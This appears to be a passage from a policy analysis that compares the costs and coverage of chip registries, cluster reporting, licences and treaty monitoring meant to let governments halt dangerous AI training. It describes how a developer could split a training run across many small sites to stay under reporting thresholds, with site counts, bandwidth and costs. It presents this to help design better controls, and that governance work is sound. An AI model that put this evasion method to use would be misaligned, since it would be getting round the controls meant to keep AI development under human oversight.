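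The strictest threshold is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so most of its costs would come from the halt itself. Its monitoring would be a peacetime cost only if governments introduced it before the halt, and Scher and colleagues do suggest starting with cheaper confidence-building measures.

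### What officials could find without a register

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Epoch found the buildings for just 15 percent of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

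A government that ordered a halt could therefore phone the main owners and ask for the addresses of their clusters. A register of the largest clusters would save it that step and make it harder for an owner to leave a site out, but it would identify few owners the government didn't already know about. Officials would learn more about the 3.4 million other chips from sales records than from the register.

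Satellites also help find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and possibly unreliable below that. They conclude that finding hidden clusters becomes unworkable as the threshold falls, but tracking new chips from the factory still works.

### The designs compared

M marks a measured figure, E an estimate calculated from published figures or stated assumptions, and J a judgement. Costs are yearly unless the cell is marked otherwise.

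| Design | Who files, and how many | Filing | Checking | Delay | Secrets exposed | Small owners | Competitiveness | What officials would know on the day of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales record | 3 chipmakers (E) | $0.2 million (E) | None included (J) | None (J) | Customer lists (J) | No effect (J) | Almost no effect (J) | First buyers and delivery addresses (J) |
| Global supply registry | Perhaps 50 designers, factories and suppliers (J) | $3.3 million (E) | $1.2 million (E) | None (J) | Output and customers, seen by several countries (J) | No effect (J) | Small if all makers join (J) | Chips made worldwide and their first buyers (J) |
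| Cluster reporting at 10^20 | 20 to 50 companies (J) | $1.3–3.3 million (E) | None included (J) | None (J) | Capacity and plans (J) | No effect at first (J) | Almost no effect (J) | Largest clusters, about three months out of date at worst (J) |
| US registry of large clusters | The same companies and 3 makers (J) | $1.5–3.5 million (E) | $2.5–12.5 million (E) | None (J) | Capacity and chip locations (J) | Some effect at 10^19 (J) | Small (J) | Largest clusters, with locations roughly checked (J) |
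| Chip registry for all owners | 10,000 owners (J) | $16 million (E) | $10–20 million, plus $160 million once (E) | None (J) | Every owner's holdings (J) | 8 hours a year each (E) | Small, but allies may object (J) | Current owners and addresses (J) |
| Data-centre registry at 1 megawatt | 10,000 sites (E) | $16 million (E) | $150 million (E) | None (J) | Sensitive government sites (J) | A short form (J) | Small (J) | Buildings that could hold about 1,000 H100s (J) |
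| Location verification alone | Operators of 1,000 foreign sites (J) | Little (J) | $3.3–13.3 million, plus $16 million once (E) | None (J) | Chip locations (J) | Installation work (J) | Some buyers may object (J) | Rough location of connected chips (J) |
| Export licence | Exporters, with 38,000 applications for all goods (M) | About $100 a form (E) | $80,000 for a site with 200 customers (E) | 38 days on average (M) | Buyers' owners and customers (J) | Can be heavy (J) | Largest risk to foreign sales (J) | First foreign destination, and nothing about domestic clusters (J) |
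| Licence to operate at 10^20 | 20 to 50 companies (J) | $1.3–3.3 million (E) | $2.7 million for reviewers (E) | $0 to $100 million per month for 100,000 chips (E) | Capacity and plans (J) | No effect at first (J) | Depends on delay (J) | Largest clusters and who can shut them down (J) |
| Licence that the chip checks | Makers and owners of new chips (J) | Little, if automatic (J) | $30 million once per 100,000 chips (E) | $1.2 million per 100,000 chips, from errors (E) | Depends on the design (J) | Same cost per chip (J) | Foreign distrust (J) | How to stop new chips without finding them (J) |
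| Treaty monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Perhaps 20,000 clusters (J) | $32 million (E) | $600 million (E) | Time to move chips (J) | Very high (J) | Heaviest effect (J) | Small among members (J) | Nearly every cluster that matters (J) |

Only two cells in the table contain measurements, and both cover export licences of every kind. Most of the estimates use prices from earlier sections, such as $15,000 for a site visit and $200 for an hour of filing. The estimates for the 1-megawatt registry and the treaty are based on a short form that takes eight hours to complete. For the supply registry, inspectors would visit 20 chip factories four times a year.

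The treaty's row is the least certain. It assumes that 5 percent of the world's chips are in small clusters averaging 50 chips, which gives about 20,000 clusters. Stationing five inspectors at each would cost about $24 billion a year at $240,000 per inspector. The treaty would instead gather the chips into monitored facilities. If there were 500 of these, five inspectors at each would cost $600 million a year, not counting the cost of moving the chips.

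### Lower thresholds and longer lists

Lowering the threshold from 50,000 H100s to about 1,000 would raise the number of filers from perhaps 50 to perhaps 10,000. If each filer needed the 333 hours that BIS expected, the total cost would rise from $3.3 million to about $670 million. To keep a low threshold affordable, a government would have to ask fewer questions. A short form would reduce the total to $16 million.

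Many of the extra filers would also be irrelevant. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI. A 1-megawatt rule would therefore mostly register banks, web hosts and government computer rooms, some of them secret. This is a strong reason to count only AI chips and exempt the rest of the industry.

### Splitting a training run to stay below the threshold

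Even a very low threshold may not catch a developer who splits a training run across many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates a developer who keeps every site within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and trains for up to two years.

In the simplest version, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After a set number of steps, the sites exchange compressed summaries of the changes to their copies, average them and resume training. They need only an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

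This makes training less efficient. Training longer between exchanges wastes about 2 to 10 percent of the work, and compression wastes about 1 percent. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most, and in some runs it leaves only 15 percent of the work useful. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. The last column gives the size of a well-planned run in one place that would produce an equally good model.

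| Size of the split run, in operations | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Equally good run in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The largest run would use about 75,000 H100s, but about 6,300 H100s training together could produce a model at least as good in the same time. To stay off the register, the developer would have bought 12 times as much hardware. At 10^25 operations, it would need about four times as much, or about three times if model quality is ignored.

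These results rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. He based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many. He is confident that split runs can exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 operations.

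Few developers would split a training run just to avoid paperwork. At 10^25 operations, the extra hardware would cost roughly $20 million, while the filing duty costs about $67,000 a year. A developer who expected a halt and meant to ignore it would have a much stronger reason to split the run. A high threshold can therefore work well in peacetime and still miss the developers most likely to defy an order.

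A high threshold also makes evasion cheaper, because the developer can use fewer, larger hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites of 5,000, all far below the 10^20 threshold. They argue that a national government could easily afford this split even if it added 30 percent to the cost. The threshold would have to be in the tens of chips to impose the heavy losses in Rahman's simulation.

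Sales records are a cheaper way to detect large chip holdings, because a company that buys 75,000 chips appears in them however many buildings it uses. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location verification because splitting a training run across sites requires more chips in total, which makes the run harder to hide. He also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, because thousands of sites need many workers and any of them could report the operation. Chips sold before the records began would still be missing from them, and an evader could combine those chips with newer ones.

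Rahman would also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He calculates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites for the same quality and would pay about 50 percent more for a run of 10^25 operations. He expects little burden on ordinary owners because an eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes. But by his own figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 192 gigabytes and is more than twice as fast as an H100. Eight of these chips exceed both limits, so a laboratory with just one eight-chip server would have to register.

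### A break-even test

A design is worth its yearly cost, c, if

c < p × B,

where p is the chance that a government orders a halt in a given year and B is the benefit of being ready for it. If c is $100 million and p is 1 percent, B must exceed $10 billion.

Part of B doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, because good records could keep officials from shutting down more chips than they need to. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 a month for an idle chip, a register that kept ten million chips running during a one-month halt would provide $10 billion of benefit. Ten million chips is half the world's leading AI chips, so a $100 million register probably needs a further benefit, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, to break even. Makers' records and cluster reports together cost at most $3.5 million and would break even with a benefit of $350 million, equivalent to keeping 350,000 chips running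 for a month.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, which should be the chance of a halt that would occur with or without the register. If the register made a halt more likely by changing the politics, counting that increase in p would make the register look more valuable merely because of its political effect.

The same test works for each addition to a design. Suppose the benefit rises in proportion to the share of chips that officials could locate within a day, starting from the 15 percent that Epoch found. The later shares are judgements. The last column shows how much locating every chip must be worth for the addition to pay for itself when p is 1 percent.

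| Addition | Added yearly cost | Share located afterwards | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales records | $0.2 million | 60% | $44 million |
| Reports from the largest cluster owners | $3.3 million | 75% | $2.2 billion |
| Short reports from 10,000 chip owners | $16 million | 85% | $16 billion |
| Timed signals and some visits | $52 million | 90% | $100 billion |
| 1-megawatt registry with yearly visits | $166 million | 92% | $830 billion |
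| Treaty monitoring | $632 million | 99% | $900 billion |

The cost of timed signals includes installation, spread over five years. A government that valued complete readiness at $10 billion would pay for only the first two rows, while one that valued it at $1 trillion would pay for all six.

### What would change the ranking

Raising p to 10 percent would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth and make more of the additions worth buying, but it would not change their order. Different judged shares could. If owners' declarations were so unreliable that timed signals and visits added 20 percentage points instead of five, the value needed would drop to $26 billion. If the signals and visits were also cheap to set up, they might belong before the 10,000 short reports.

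Delay can be the largest cost of a licence to operate. If officials finish their reviews during construction, the licence costs a few million dollars more than cluster reporting. If they delayed ten clusters of 100,000 chips by a month each year, the licence would cost another $1 billion and rank below every addition in the table. A licence lets officials confirm a shutdown plan, but they could require the same plan in a report.

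The largest uncertainty is whether the benefit rises in proportion to the number of chips located. If a halt is meant to stop the leading companies for a few months, finding 75 percent of the chips could provide most of the benefit. But Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for two of Rahman's largest split runs. If they are right, locating the first 90 percent might be worth little without the rest, and the expensive additions could matter most.

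Scher and colleagues also point out that a halt in one country would give its rivals time to catch up. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A domestic register might therefore be cheap and complete and still have a small B, unless other countries were ready to stop too.

### Cheap ways to improve a design

Having makers file instead of owners saves the most, cutting filing costs from about $16 million to $0.2 million. Companies that design chips for their own data centres would have to count as makers. To keep track of second-hand chips, the government could require a report only when an owner sells more than, say, 500. If there were 200 such sales a year and each report took two hours, the reports would cost $80,000 a year.

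Filing yearly instead of quarterly, with a short notice of any large purchase or move, would save 50 cluster owners about $1.25 million a year.

Thresholds also need regular adjustment. Faster chips are a reason to raise them, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them because developers can reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. Their proposed treaty would restrict AI research partly to avoid such reductions.

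A peacetime register can't follow the second trend for long without including ordinary computers. A reasonable compromise would be to have makers record every sale and to set the threshold for cluster reports each year at a fixed share of the largest known cluster, which would keep the number of filers small. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limits, and they note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full approval from Parliament.

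If a government insists on licences, it should review applications while the site is under construction, which can avoid the cost of idle chips.

Officials could also reuse records that companies already produce. Domestic sellers could report in the same format that exporters already use for monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in five countries. According to Ansari, cloud companies' billing systems already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are networked. These records don't cover a developer's own data centre or show when a customer splits its work among several providers. But if accepting them in place of new forms halved the 333 hours, 50 companies would save about $1.7 million a year.

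Some of those savings could pay for a yearly drill in which officials call every contact on the list and ask how long a shutdown would take. At ten hours per company, a drill for 50 companies would cost $100,000. Officials would also learn which phone numbers no longer work.
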